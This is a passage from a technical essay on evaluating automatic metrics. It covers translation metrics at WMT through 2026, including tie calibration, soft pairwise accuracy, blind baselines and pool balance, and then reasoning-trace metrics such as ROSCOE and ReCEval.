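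Single translations need a different version because ties are common. **Tie-calibrated accuracy**, which Deutsch and colleagues proposed in 2023, counts a pair as correct if the metric and the human raters rank the two translations the same way or both score them as tied. In their example, six translations with human penalties of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2 form 15 pairs. A coarse metric that gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1 gets 14 pairs right, or 93 per cent. A finer metric that gives 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.20, 1.1 and 1.9 correctly ranks all nine pairs in which the raters saw a difference. But it misses all six ties because it never gives two translations the same score, so its accuracy is only 60 per cent.

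To make the comparison fair, *tie calibration* finds the threshold that gives the metric its highest accuracy and treats any smaller difference in scores as a tie. A threshold of 0.2 raises the finer metric's accuracy to 100 per cent. Perrella and colleagues object to choosing the threshold on the test data because they say it favours metrics with continuous scores. Deutsch and colleagues defend the practice because the best threshold can differ a lot between data sets, especially if one has many more ties than the other. Either way, readers need to know how common ties are, because calling every pair a tie was right 53 per cent of the time on the 2022 English–German data.

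WMT adopted **soft pairwise accuracy** (SPA) for the system level in 2024. It asks whether the metric is as confident as the people are, as well as whether it prefers the same system. Thompson and colleagues measure confidence with a permutation test. They take two systems' scores on every passage, randomly swap the two scores on some passages, and recompute the difference between the averages. After 1,000 rounds, the p-value is the share of rounds in which the difference was at least as large as the real one. A value near 0 means that the first system is clearly better, a value near 1 that the second is, and 0.5 that the scores can't separate them. Then

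$$\mathrm{SPA} = 1 - \text{mean over all system pairs of } \lvert p_{\text{human}} - p_{\text{metric}} \rvert$$

Suppose three systems, A, B and C, produce these p-values:

| Pair | Human p | Metric p | Difference | Same preference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 | Yes |
| A and B | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.50 | No |
| B and C | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | Yes |

The differences average 0.53/3 = 0.177, so SPA is 0.823. Pairwise accuracy is 2/3, because the metric reverses A and B, the pair people were unsure about. Another metric with p-values of 0.20, 0.02 and 0.95 for the same pairs would reverse B and C, which people were almost certain about. Its pairwise accuracy would also be 2/3, but its SPA would be 0.50.

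SPA also separates metrics more finely than pairwise accuracy does. With 14 systems there are 91 pairs, so pairwise accuracy can take only 92 values. In one 2022 test, 21 metrics shared 11 values of pairwise accuracy, while SPA gave each metric a different score. Lavie and colleagues ran both measures in 2025 and got very similar rankings, but SPA split the metrics into 20 statistically distinct groups and pairwise accuracy into only 10. An SPA of 0.6 is worse than it looks, because a metric that can't separate any of the systems, with p-values of 0.5 throughout, still gets at least 0.5.

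DiIanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, criticise tie-calibrated accuracy for treating a trivial difference between two translations like a serious one. They built artificial metrics that each detected one category of human-marked error perfectly, and compared how highly each measure ranked them. Under tie-calibrated accuracy, a metric's rank correlated more strongly with the number of errors in its category (0.66) than with their severity (0.30). They propose Pairwise Difference Pearson instead, which takes the differences in score between translations of the same source and correlates the metric's differences with the human ones. Under this measure, rank correlated more strongly with severity (0.74) than with number (0.40). A single extreme score can distort it, however, as with ordinary Pearson correlation. If reasoning metrics were tested with tie-calibrated accuracy,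 one could do well by detecting frequent small slips and still miss the rare step that ruins an argument.

Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, judge a metric by how many human ratings it saves at the same statistical precision, rather than by how well it agrees with people. They combine a small set of human ratings with metric scores for many more texts. The fraction of ratings saved when comparing a pair of systems is about r², where r is the correlation between the human score differences and the metric score differences. A correlation of 0.3 saves about 9 per cent of the ratings, and saving 40 per cent takes a correlation of about 0.63. Because r is squared, even a metric that tends to disagree with people can save ratings, so a good result doesn't justify using the metric without human ratings.

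### Blind baselines

A metric can agree with human ratings without measuring what the raters were judging. To detect this, Perrella and colleagues trained *blind baselines*, which they call sentinel metrics, on several years of WMT ratings. One receives only the source sentence, another only the reference, and a third only the candidate translation, so each lacks information that anyone would need to judge the translation.

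The source-only baseline gives every translation of a sentence the same score, so it can't judge translations. If it still ranks well, the test must be rewarding something else, such as guessing which sentences are hard. On the 2023 Chinese–English data, it came fourth when the test pooled all the translations, which exposed a fault in the test. Comparing only translations of the same source fixed the fault, and the baseline fell to joint last.

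A good score for the candidate-only baseline is harder to interpret. The baseline can legitimately measure grammar and fluency, which raters also care about, but it can't detect whether a fluent translation says what the source says. It may score well because fluency accounts for most of the differences between these translations, or because it relies on an accidental pattern, perhaps one based on length. In either case, a similar score for a real metric doesn't show that the metric compares meanings. It may still do so, since two metrics can get the same score in different ways. The baseline's rank also depends on the measure of agreement. DiIanni and Deutsch found the same candidate-only baseline in sixth place out of 26 under tie-calibrated accuracy and in 16th under their own measure.

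Blind baselines would be easy to build for reasoning. A network could predict people's ratings of traces from the trace alone or from the question alone. If the network given only the trace predicts the ratings about as well as BERTScore does, those ratings can't show that BERTScore detects whether a trace answers the question.

### How the pool of systems decides which metrics win

Even with good ratings and a good measure, the result of a test depends on which systems are compared. In *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025) divide translation quality into *adequacy*, how well the translation conveys the meaning of the source, and *fluency*, how grammatical and natural it is. They treat the total MQM penalty as the sum of an adequacy penalty and a fluency penalty. Whichever penalty varies more between systems has more influence on the human ranking, so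 metrics sensitive to that aspect of quality look better.

Here are two invented pools of three systems. Lower penalties are better, and in both pools the more adequate systems are less fluent.

| | Adequacy penalties | Fluency penalties | Total penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool 1 | 1, 3, 5 | 3, 2, 1 | 4, 5, 6 |
| Pool 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 5, 3, 1 | 6, 5, 4 |

A metric that measures adequacy perfectly and ignores fluency gets every pair right in Pool 1 and every pair wrong in Pool 2. A metric that measures only fluency does the opposite. Which of the two a researcher would recommend therefore depends on which pool they used.

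Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, describe a pool by its *balance parameter*:

$$\beta = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{adequacy})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{adequacy}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{fluency})}$$

The variances are those of the systems' average penalties. β is 1 if the systems differ only in adequacy and 0 if they differ only in fluency. It is 0.8 for Pool 1 and 0.2 for Pool 2. β also equals adequacy's share of the squared gaps between pairs of systems, which is why it affects measures that compare pairs. In Pool 1 the squared gaps add up to 24 for adequacy and 6 for fluency, so adequacy's share is 24/30, or 0.8.

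Real WMT pools vary more in adequacy than in fluency. Across five data sets from 2023 and 2024, Shayegh and colleagues found an average variance of 0.36 for adequacy and 0.12 for fluency, which corresponds to a β of about 0.75. Some of this difference may reflect a belief among translation experts that adequacy errors are worse, but some comes from which systems were in the pool. To test the effect of the pool, they built a more balanced one from the existing translations. One artificial system supplied the most adequate translation of each passage, another the second most adequate, and so on, and a matching set did the same for fluency. When metrics were ranked by pairwise accuracy on the new pool, a large version of COMETKiwi fell from first place to seventh, and a version of MetricX that they had trained themselves rose from seventh to third.

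Shayegh and Kazemi object that such artificial systems are unlike any real one, and instead change β by giving real systems different weights. On the 2023 Chinese–English data, the rankings of the MetricX and xCOMET metrics they compared changed repeatedly as β changed, but on the 2024 English–German data they stayed largely stable. Controlling β doesn't make a test reliable, because the same β can favour adequacy to different degrees in different data sets, and removing systems at random still changes the rankings when β stays fixed.

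Other features of a pool also matter. Some translation systems train on the metrics that later score them. When Lavie and colleagues left out the 2025 systems that might have done so, COMET-22's system-level agreement with people rose from 0.709 to 0.770. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (2026) suggests that metrics are easier to tell apart in languages such as Icelandic, Zulu and Hausa, where translation quality varies more, than in English–Czech, where most systems do well. It also describes a Czech–Ukrainian test in which the default ROUGE software discarded all Cyrillic letters. ROUGE's scores were so poor that the metrics became easier to rank, which made the test look more reliable than it was.

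One could define a similar β for the balance in a pool of reasoning traces, with faithfulness in place of adequacy and plausibility in place of fluency. If half the traces come from a weak model that rambles and half from a strong one that writes clearly, the traces differ mostly in plausibility, and a metric that gives higher scores to polished text will agree well with raters. If all the traces are equally faithful, β is 0, and even perfect agreement with raters would not show that the metric can detect an unfaithful trace. To test whether it can, researchers would need traces that are about equally plausible but differ in faithfulness, with labels from experiments on the models, since raters can't see the computation. The two machines that print the same carrying method for 36 + 59, when only one of them used it, are the extreme case, with a β of 1. A similarity metric has to give their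 traces the same score against any given reference.

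## What the translation metric tests found

The translation metric tests had a fairly clear result in 2022, a different one in 2025, and another in 2026. Some of these changes came from the metrics, but many came from the texts, languages and references used, and from how the organisers measured agreement.

### From BLEU to neural metrics

BLEU was the standard metric when the WMT exercise began in 2007, and researchers kept using it long after other metrics had started to agree better with human judgments. Outlying systems had also helped BLEU's reputation by distorting Pearson's correlation. Embedding metrics such as BERTScore and YiSi-1 appeared in 2019, and learned metrics such as BLEURT and COMET followed from 2020.

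The official rankings took a little longer to change. In 2021 the organisers ranked metrics by pairwise accuracy on only three language pairs. This gave too few comparisons to separate them, and eight metrics shared first place, including chrF but not COMET. A year later the organisers concluded that neural metrics were better and more robust, and advised researchers to stop using BLEU. Learned metrics did well again in the next two editions, so by 2024 few people expected an overlap metric to rank near the top.

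### The 2025 results

Lavie and colleagues tested 48 automatic raters in 2025. Nine were baselines, mostly well-known older metrics, and 27 were entries from research teams. The other 12 were LLM judges, general language models that the organisers prompted to rate each translation on a scale like the human raters'. These judges saw no reference translations or examples of rated translations. Here are some of the results, averaged over the 14 language pairs that had references. The system-level figure is soft pairwise accuracy, and the segment-level figure is tie-calibrated accuracy.

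| Metric | Type | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 | Embedding | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Overlap | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BERTScore | Embedding | 0.770 | 0.553 |
| BLEU | Overlap | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| COMET-22 | Learned | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| TASER-Ref | LLM judge with reference | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| GPT-4.1 | LLM judge | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4 | LLM judge | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| Candidate-only baseline | Blind | 0.572 | 0.494 |
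| Source-only baseline | Blind | 0.509 | 0.193 |

YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore took the top three places at the segment level, ahead of every learned metric. GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 were among the best raters at the system level but fell far behind at the segment level. TASER-Ref, a research team's entry that prompts OpenAI's reasoning model o3, was the only rater close to the top at both levels.

This seems to favour embedding metrics, because selecting or rewarding individual reasoning traces requires agreement at the segment level. The segment-level scores need to be compared with what a useless metric would get, which can be estimated from the source-only baseline. That baseline ties every pair, so it is right only when the human raters did the same. Its accuracy of 0.193 means that the raters tied about 19 per cent of pairs and had a preference on the other 81 per cent. A metric that assigned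 random numbers would miss all the ties and get half the remaining pairs right, for an accuracy of about 0.40.

YiSi-1's 0.558 is better than that, but not by much. Even if all its correct answers came from pairs on which people had a preference, it would have ranked only 69 per cent of those pairs correctly, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. For COMET-22 the maximum is 67 per cent. So when people preferred one of two translations, the best similarity metric of 2025 picked the wrong one at least three times in ten, on texts and languages for which translation researchers had spent years improving such metrics.

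Lavie and colleagues also worked out how large a difference in average score between two systems must be to be meaningful. A BERTScore gap of 0.0029 gives an 80 per cent chance that a significance test on the metric's own scores will find a difference. A gap of 0.014, almost five times as large, is needed for an 80 per cent chance that the human ratings also differ significantly. The corresponding gaps are 0.0013 and 0.0078 for YiSi-1, and 0.87 and 3.0 for BLEU, which is scored from 0 to 100. A researcher could therefore report a statistically significant gain in BERTScore for a change that human raters would be unlikely to detect.

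### Why LLM judges fell behind on single translations

Claude 4's segment-level accuracy of 0.352 is lower than the 0.40 that random numbers would get. A likely explanation is that it often gave several translations the same score, since tie calibration can't break existing ties. It is less likely that Claude 4 judged individual translations worse than chance, because it ranked systems almost as well as any other rater.

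Suppose a judge scores 60 per cent of pairs as ties, regardless of whether people did, and gets 75 per cent of the others right when people had a preference. Its accuracy is

$$0.60 \times 0.193 + 0.40 \times 0.807 \times 0.75 = 0.36$$

which is close to Claude 4's. When this judge does express a preference, it is right more often than YiSi-1, yet its accuracy is much lower. At the system level its ties matter much less, because the average over many passages still shows which system it prefers.

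The results for other LLM judges fit this explanation. GEMBA-v2 uses the smaller GPT-4.1 mini with a different prompt, and its segment-level accuracy was 0.533, compared with 0.489 for GPT-4.1. A smaller model is unlikely to be better at assessing translations, so the difference probably comes from how each judge converts its assessment into a score.

Ties can't explain why overlap and embedding metrics beat learned ones, since all three kinds produce finely graded scores. Lavie and colleagues call this result surprising and offer several possible reasons. They had chosen difficult source texts, the segments were now as long as paragraphs, each language pair had fewer segments, and the languages and translation quality varied more than before.

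Longer texts and new languages would plausibly hurt learned metrics most. COMET-22 was trained on ratings collected up to 2019, mostly of single sentences in a limited set of languages, while chrF counts characters the same way in any language and at any length. Fewer segments would make every metric's result noisier, but that alone wouldn't favour the older ones. Part of the gap at the system level also came from translation systems that had trained on learned metrics. COMET-22's agreement rose when those systems were excluded, but only to the level of the overlap and embedding metrics.

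Splitting the long texts into sentences didn't solve the problem. SEGALE-QE, which does this, reached 0.654 at the system level and 0.509 at the segment level, while a reference-free version of MetricX-25 that scored whole passages reached 0.681 and 0.524. These results give no sign that splitting helps, but they are only weak evidence against it because the two systems differ in other ways.

### A score without the source or the reference

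The candidate-only baseline still reached a segment-level accuracy of 0.494. If 0.40 is chance and YiSi-1's 0.558 is the best result, the baseline covered almost three fifths of the gap between them. It also beat GPT-4.1 and COMETKiwi (0.484), a learned metric that uses the source as well as the candidate.

This shows that much of what a metric needs for a respectable segment-level score is visible in the translation alone, such as clumsy grammar, unnatural phrasing or text in the wrong language. It doesn't show that YiSi-1 relies on such clues. YiSi-1 has no model of good writing and can only compare a translation with the reference, although fluent translations will tend to be closer to a fluent reference. The overlap between the two metrics' correct answers would help to settle whether YiSi-1 relies on these clues, but it can't be calculated from the averages.

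The baseline did much worse at the system level. It scored 0.572, only slightly above the roughly 0.5 that a metric with no information gets, while YiSi-1 scored 0.791. Ranking these translation systems evidently required more than measuring fluency, perhaps because most of them now produce fluent text.

### When the reference is weak

Metrics can perform considerably better with a reference. Two of the 2025 entries came in versions with and without one, which allows a fairly clean comparison. With the reference, TASER's segment-level accuracy rose from 0.499 to 0.549 and its system-level agreement from 0.833 to 0.846. MetricX-25's segment-level accuracy rose from 0.524 to 0.539 and its system-level agreement from 0.681 to 0.727.

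But these averages cover references of very different quality. The human raters scored the reference translations alongside the machine ones, so Lavie and colleagues could compare language pairs with good and bad references. In five language pairs, including English–Icelandic and English–Estonian, the reference was better than every machine translation system. In three others it was mediocre. Out of 19 translations, the English–Chinese reference ranked between 11th and 13th and the English–Russian one between 9th and 11th. The Czech–German reference ranked between 9th and 12th out of 21.

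System-level agreement was lower for languages with weak references than for those with strong ones, by 0.163 for YiSi-1, 0.152 for chrF, 0.151 for BLEU and 0.148 for BERTScore. The drop was only 0.043 for COMET-22, which also uses the source text. A translation that is better than the reference differs from it where it improves on it, and a metric that rewards closeness to the reference lowers the score for those differences. When several systems translate better than the reference, such a metric cannot reliably rank the best of them first.

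Many reference-free LLM judges gained agreement in the same comparison, including Command R7B (+0.201), Llama 3.1 8B (+0.199) and Qwen 2.5 7B (+0.178). These judges don't use a reference, so reference quality can't explain their gains. The two groups of languages must differ in some other way, and the most likely difference is that small models handle Chinese, Russian and German better than Icelandic or Estonian. Agreement for GPT-4.1, which presumably handles all of them fairly well, changed by only −0.030.

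The 0.163 figure is only a rough estimate of the damage, because one group has just five language pairs and the other has three. The second group is unlikely to be just harder to judge, since so many reference-free judges did better on it. Weak references remain the best explanation for why the five metrics that depend entirely on the reference declined the most.

The same thing can easily happen with reasoning. Suppose a developer scores a new model's traces against solutions from last year's model. If the new model finds a shorter proof or avoids an old mistake, its trace will be further from the reference and its score will drop. Translation researchers could detect the problem because people had rated the references too, but few people who score reasoning traces have such ratings.

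### The 2026 exercise

The next findings paper again reached a different conclusion. Its subtitle is "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators", according to the conference programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on translation models by Tencent's Hunyuan team, reproduces some of the paper's figures, which are averages over eight translation directions, including Czech to Vietnamese and English to Northern Sámi.

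| Metric | Uses a reference? | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | No | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 0.920 | 0.735 |
| chrF | Yes | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| COMET-22 | Yes | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| BERTScore | Yes | 0.858 | 0.496 |
| COMETKiwi | No | 0.724 | 0.426 |

LLM judges now led at both the segment and system levels, without using a reference translation. The reversal seen in 2025 had disappeared, at least among the strongest judges. Tencent's own judge, TransRubric, prompts the same Gemini model to list errors against a set of criteria. It scored slightly higher than plain Gemini at the segment level (0.744) and slightly lower at the system level (0.920).

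The models probably did improve, but the organisers had also changed the segment-level measure to a version of DiIanni and Deutsch's Pairwise Difference Pearson. This is a correlation, so a judge loses little by giving two slightly different translations the same score. If ties held GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 back in 2025, the change of measure alone would have raised their position. The new figures, such as chrF's correlation of 0.601 in 2026, also can't be compared directly with the old ones, such as its accuracy of 0.554 in 2025.

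The human ratings changed as well. According to WMT, raters now saw three translations at once and marked the errors in each before scoring it, a method called *contrastive ESA*. *Pterodactyl* (Garland and Berger, 2026), which describes one of the 2026 entries, points out that nobody could know in advance how these ratings would differ from earlier ones. Seeing translations side by side should help raters score them consistently, which would raise the agreement between their scores and any metric that makes the same distinctions.

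Switching to corrected or synthetic references might also favour similarity metrics, because such references would resemble the machine translations more closely. It might instead favour whichever system produced the text that the editors corrected, regardless of its quality. The published rows aren't enough to separate these effects.

The embedding metric BERTScore did worse at both levels than chrF, which counts matching runs of characters, and the gap was wide on single segments. The choice of languages may be one cause. The version of BERTScore in the exercise takes its embeddings from XLM-RoBERTa, an encoder for about a hundred languages that probably saw little or no Northern Sámi in training. An encoder can place texts with similar meanings close together only if it has learned the language. Its usefulness on reasoning traces may likewise depend on how well it has learned their notation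 and style.

The subtitle's claim about compact models has support in *CompactQE*, where Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues prompted open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters to score translations and mark their errors in a single pass. At the system level, these models agreed with people better than traditional neural metrics did. But size and openness don't guarantee a good result. In the 2026 figures, an entry built on the open 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 reached only 0.510 at the segment level, about the same as BERTScore.

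Cheap LLM judges weaken one argument for similarity scores, that no other method is affordable for scoring a large number of texts. But like similarity scores, LLM judges have no access to the model's computation.

### How far people agree with each other

Noise in the human ratings limits any metric's agreement with them, and people's ratings of a single translation vary widely. The Tencent team asked ten annotators who had majored in English to score 651 translations between Chinese and English from 0 to 100. The standard deviation of the ten scores for the same translation averaged 15.57 points. Translation experts revised and averaged the ten sets of scores to make a gold standard. *Hy-MT3* reports that the annotators' preferences matched the gold standard on 54.7 per cent of pairs on average, while TransRubric's matched it on 59.9 per cent.

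YiSi-1 might therefore evaluate translations better than its 2025 segment-level score suggests. The remedy is to use more raters for each translation, or a protocol that helps them agree.

On specialised texts, however, metrics can agree with people less closely than people agree with each other. Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, tested metrics on translations about chemistry, a subject missing from the metrics' training data. The metrics' agreement with people was between 0.78 and 0.83, compared with 0.96 between the people themselves. Taken alone, 0.8 would look like a good result. Schmidt and colleagues recommend always comparing a metric's agreement with the agreement between human raters, and there is at least as much reason to do this when applying a translation metric to reasoning traces.

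### What the ratings miss in long texts

Most of these tests score one segment at a time, even when raters can see the whole document. In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026) tested whether such ratings reflect how coherent a document is. They used English texts from the 2025 exercise, with Korean translations by nine machine systems and one human translator. Some documents were coherent, with every segment from the same translator. In others, successive segments came from different translators, so names, terms and levels of politeness could change from one paragraph to the next. In a third condition, raters saw each segment alone.

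Ten professional translators made 18,420 judgments without knowing which kind of document they were rating. The average score was 86.11 for the coherent documents and 86.93 for the mixtures. The raters marked about the same number of errors in both (2.31 and 2.37 per segment), and the errors in the mixtures weren't concentrated near the joins.

The raters could have noticed the difference. In a separate check, three people saw 102 pairs of passages, each with one coherent and one mixed passage, and picked the coherent one as the work of a single translator 87.3 per cent of the time. Kim and colleagues conclude that the rating method is at fault, because raters score each segment and have no place to record that two good segments don't belong together.

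They also ran 14 automatic metrics on the same documents, and none gave the coherent documents meaningfully different scores. Six of these metrics, including chrF, couldn't have done so because they score each segment separately, and a segment gets the same score whichever document it is in. The results for the other eight are more informative because those metrics take in neighbouring sentences or the entire document. One of the eight, an LLM judge designed to assess whole documents, also failed to separate the two kinds. BERTScore and YiSi-1 weren't among the 14, but they can't separate the two kinds either when they score segments one by one.

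The experiment was limited to one language pair, and its literary texts came from only two documents. The mixtures kept every sentence in its original order, so they were inconsistent in style and wording but still told the same story. Shuffled paragraphs or a pronoun that refers to the wrong person might have produced a clearer response.

A reasoning trace depends on the connections between its parts much more than most translations do. One could build a trace in the same way, taking the first step from one solution and the second from another. Each step would be sensible, but the second would use a quantity the first never computed. People rating the trace step by step may well miss this fault, and their ratings would then give a metric no training signal for it. Given the 87.3 per cent result, asking people directly whether the whole trace is coherent may produce better ratings.

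## Similarity metrics applied to reasoning traces

There is no yearly public evaluation like WMT's for metrics that score reasoning traces, so the evidence on how well they work comes from separate studies with different traces and raters. The first large study, *ROSCOE* (Golovneva, Chen and colleagues, 2022), came from Meta. It introduced 18 scores and compared them with expert judgments of 965 traces. Developers of later metrics have reused its scores, annotated traces and measure of agreement.

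### How ROSCOE scores a trace

ROSCOE splits a trace into steps, and an encoder computes an embedding for each one. It does the same for the sentences of the question, including any passage that comes with it. If the trace has steps $h_1, \dots, h_N$ and the question has sentences $s_1, \dots, s_T$, the alignment of step i with the question is

$$\alpha_i = \frac{1 + \max_j \cos(h_i, s_j)}{2}$$

The formula takes the highest cosine similarity between the step and any sentence in the question, then rescales it to run from 0 to 1. This is BERTScore's greedy matching with whole steps in place of tokens.

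Golovneva and colleagues call the average of these alignments "Faithfulness-Step". They intend it to detect traces that misread the question or are vague or irrelevant. It measures how close the steps are to the question and uses no information about the model that wrote the trace. Suppose the three steps of a trace have highest cosine similarities to the question of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Their alignments are 0.95, 0.80 and 0.65, and the score is 0.80. Replacing the last two steps with sentences copied from the question would raise the score to 0.98, even though most of the reasoning would be gone.

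Other scores in the suite use the same alignments differently. Reasoning Alignment compares the steps with a reference solution instead of the question. Missing Step aligns each reference step with the trace and keeps only the lowest alignment, so a single absent step lowers the score. Repetition-Step compares the trace's steps with each other and is low if any two are nearly the same. Semantic Coverage-Chain is the whole-text cosine between the trace and the reference, rescaled the same way.

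Some of the scores don't measure similarity. Self-Consistency penalises a trace if two of its steps seem to contradict each other. It checks for contradictions with a *natural language inference* (NLI) model, a classifier that estimates whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Perplexity-Chain measures how predictable the text is to GPT-2, an early language model.

### What the annotators judged

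The 965 traces answered questions from five datasets: 200 from GSM8K (school maths problems), 210 from DROP (questions about a passage), 151 from e-SNLI (whether one sentence implies another), 195 from CosmosQA and 209 from SemEval (both everyday common sense). Language models wrote all of the traces, so their errors occurred naturally.

Five expert annotators rated whether each trace answered the question "in a well-justified manner", from 1 (incomprehensible and wrong) to 5 (clear and correct). They also marked individual steps for errors such as contradicting the question, faulty logic or repetition. Each trace took about two and a half minutes. Golovneva and colleagues had struggled to get accurate annotations from crowd workers, even at more than $30 an hour.

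The annotators judged validity, plausibility and whether the answer was right, so even perfect agreement with them would not show that a metric can detect an unfaithful trace.

To measure agreement, Golovneva and colleagues used *Somers' D*. It considers every pair of traces that people rated differently:

$$D = \frac{\text{pairs the metric ranks as people do} - \text{pairs it ranks the other way}}{\text{all pairs that people rated differently}}$$

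Suppose a metric gives three sound traces 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two flawed ones 0.7 and 0.5. Of the six pairs with one sound and one flawed trace, it ranks five correctly and one incorrectly, so D is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. D is 1 for perfect agreement, about 0 for random scores and −1 for a reversed ranking. If no two traces have the same score, the metric ranks (1 + D)/2 of the pairs correctly, which is 60 per cent when D is 0.2.

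These pairs include traces for different questions, so a metric could do well just by detecting which questions are hard, as in WMT's pooled tests. A baseline given only the question would measure this effect, but Golovneva and colleagues didn't include one.

### Agreement on natural errors

The four embedding-based ROSCOE scores for the 200 GSM8K traces use the same general-purpose encoder.

| Score | Compares the trace with | Overall quality | Factual errors | Logical errors | Missing steps |
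|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | Question | 0.173 | 0.116 | 0.138 | 0.235 |
| ROUGE-L | Question | 0.176 | 0.169 | 0.120 | 0.252 |
| Faithfulness-Step | Question | −0.061 | 0.002 | −0.192 | −0.045 |
| Repetition-Step | Nothing else | 0.322 | 0.227 | 0.192 | 0.354 |
| Perplexity-Chain | Nothing else | −0.332 | −0.273 | −0.354 | −0.408 |
| BERTScore | Reference | 0.505 | 0.475 | 0.483 | 0.627 |
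| ROUGE-L | Reference | 0.591 | 0.559 | 0.575 | 0.730 |
| Semantic Coverage-Chain | Reference | 0.411 | 0.460 | 0.381 | 0.506 |
| Reasoning Alignment | Reference | 0.712 | 0.711 | 0.655 | 0.848 |

Without a reference, a trace's similarity to the question is a weak indicator of its quality. BERTScore's value of 0.173 means it ranks about 59 per cent of pairs correctly. Faithfulness-Step does no better than chance at judging quality or detecting factual errors, even though factual errors here are contradictions of the question, which it should detect. Its agreement with human judgements of factual errors was statistically significant on only one of the five datasets, DROP.

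Repetition-Step and Perplexity-Chain are computed without the question, so they amount to blind baselines, though Golovneva and colleagues didn't present them that way. They track overall quality more closely than any score that compares the trace with the question. Perplexity-Chain does so in reverse, since people tended to give worse ratings to traces that were more predictable to GPT-2. Flipping the sign would give a fairly useful score, but it would measure a tendency of the model that wrote these traces.

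This also affects ROSCOE's best-known comparison. The paper's results summary lists the highest correlation that each group of scores, computed without a reference, reached on any type of error. For GSM8K, the highest is 0.638 for ROSCOE and 0.235 for BERTScore. The 0.638 is Repetition-Step's correlation with redundant steps, which annotators found in 13 of the 200 traces. Its correlation with overall quality is 0.322. A suite of many scores also has more chances to reach a high maximum than a single metric.

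The correlations are far higher with a reference solution, and some of ROSCOE's other scores do even better than Reasoning Alignment. The weakest of the four reference-based methods in the table is one that many people use to score traces, the cosine similarity between one vector for each whole text. It does worse than counting shared words and clearly worse than matching step by step.

It is less clear how much of the 0.712 comes from the reasoning. The last step of each trace contains the answer, and the rating scale uses the words "wrong" and "correct". A trace with a wrong answer will usually differ from the reference in its numbers as well. A program that checked only the final answer might agree with the annotators nearly as well as the metric does, and anyone with a worked solution already has the answer. ROSCOE's results don't include this comparison, which would be the most informative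 blind baseline.

References helped much less on e-SNLI. BERTScore's agreement on overall quality rose only from 0.255 to 0.362, and Reasoning Alignment reached 0.374. ROUGE-L's agreement on logical errors was −0.351, so traces with faulty logic tended to share more words with the reference than other traces. Only 17 traces had such errors, so this figure is rough. References plausibly work best for school maths, where correct solutions often go through the same few numbers, and less well where people can justify an answer in many ways.

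### Perfect scores on inserted errors

Golovneva and colleagues also tested the suite on six datasets of reference solutions, including EntailmentBank (science questions) and MATH (competition problems). A program damaged half of the solutions, for example by deleting or shuffling steps, and the test measured how well each metric separated the damaged solutions from the rest. Without a reference, the best ROSCOE scores ranged from 0.79 to 1.00 across the six datasets, and BERTScore from 0.12 to 0.46. Each figure is the maximum over the kinds of damage. ROSCOE's encoder had been trained on examples of the same kinds of damage, but general-purpose encoders did about as well on most of the datasets.

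With a reference, BERTScore and all three versions of ROUGE scored 1.000 on all six. The undamaged solutions were exact copies of the reference, so any text that differed from it was a damaged solution. A simple check for identical text would also have scored 1.000. Golovneva and colleagues explain this, but the figures are easy to misread as evidence that the metrics can detect bad reasoning. Natural traces, including sound ones, are never copies of the reference.

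### From similarity to entailment

Prasad, Saha and colleagues (2023) largely gave up similarity metrics in *RECEVAL*. They treat a trace as an informal proof and check whether each step follows from what came before and whether it helps to reach the answer.

For the first, a parser splits each step into premises and a conclusion. An NLI model then estimates the probability that the premises imply the conclusion, and separately checks the conclusion against the question and all earlier conclusions for contradictions. For the second, they calculate the *information gain* of each step, which is roughly

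$$\text{gain}_i = \log P(\text{answer} \mid \text{steps } 1 \text{ to } i) - \log P(\text{answer} \mid \text{steps } 1 \text{ to } i-1)$$

where the probabilities come from another language model, usually T5. If a step raises the probability of the answer from 0.2 to 0.6, its gain is log 3, or 1.10. A step that only repeats an earlier one has a gain near 0. The score for the whole trace is that of its worst step, so a long trace can't dilute a single bad step as it would in an average.

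Information gain measures whether a trace's steps help T5 predict the answer, not whether the model that wrote the trace used them to reach it. Every step of a clear post-hoc argument may help T5 predict the answer, so such an argument can also have high information gain. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that a trace may not reflect the model's internal reasoning, and leave the problem open.

ReCEval reused the human ratings that Golovneva and colleagues had collected for GSM8K and DROP. On overall quality for GSM8K, it reached a D of 0.36, compared with 0.28 for the best group of ROSCOE scores and 0.19 for BERTScore, all without a reference. On DROP the figures were 0.22, 0.20 and 0.13. Moving from similarity (BERTScore) to entailment (ReCEval) raised the share of correctly ranked GSM8K pairs from about 60 per cent to 68 per cent, which still leaves almost a third in the wrong order. ReCEval's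 lead was wider on most kinds of inserted error. The comparison had no blind baseline, but it included ROSCOE's repetition scores, which are computed from the trace alone and reached 0.20 on GSM8K.

Prasad and colleagues also used the scores to pick one of 20 traces that the model FLAN T5-XXL wrote for each GSM8K problem. Accuracy was 20.5 per cent with ReCEval and 19.0 per cent with the best ROSCOE scores, against 17.3 per cent when the model wrote a single trace by always choosing the most likely next word. The comparison doesn't include picking one of the 20 at random or taking the most common answer, so some of the gain may come from sampling.

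*SocREval* (He, Zhang and Roth, 2024) prompts GPT-4 to rate the trace instead of using a purpose-built metric. The prompt draws on the Socratic method of probing questions, and the method needs neither a reference nor training on human-written solutions. On four datasets, its ratings agreed with human annotations better than the earlier metrics did, including those that use a reference. A general model also did better than purpose-built scores in the 2026 translation results.

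### Fitting the scores to human ratings

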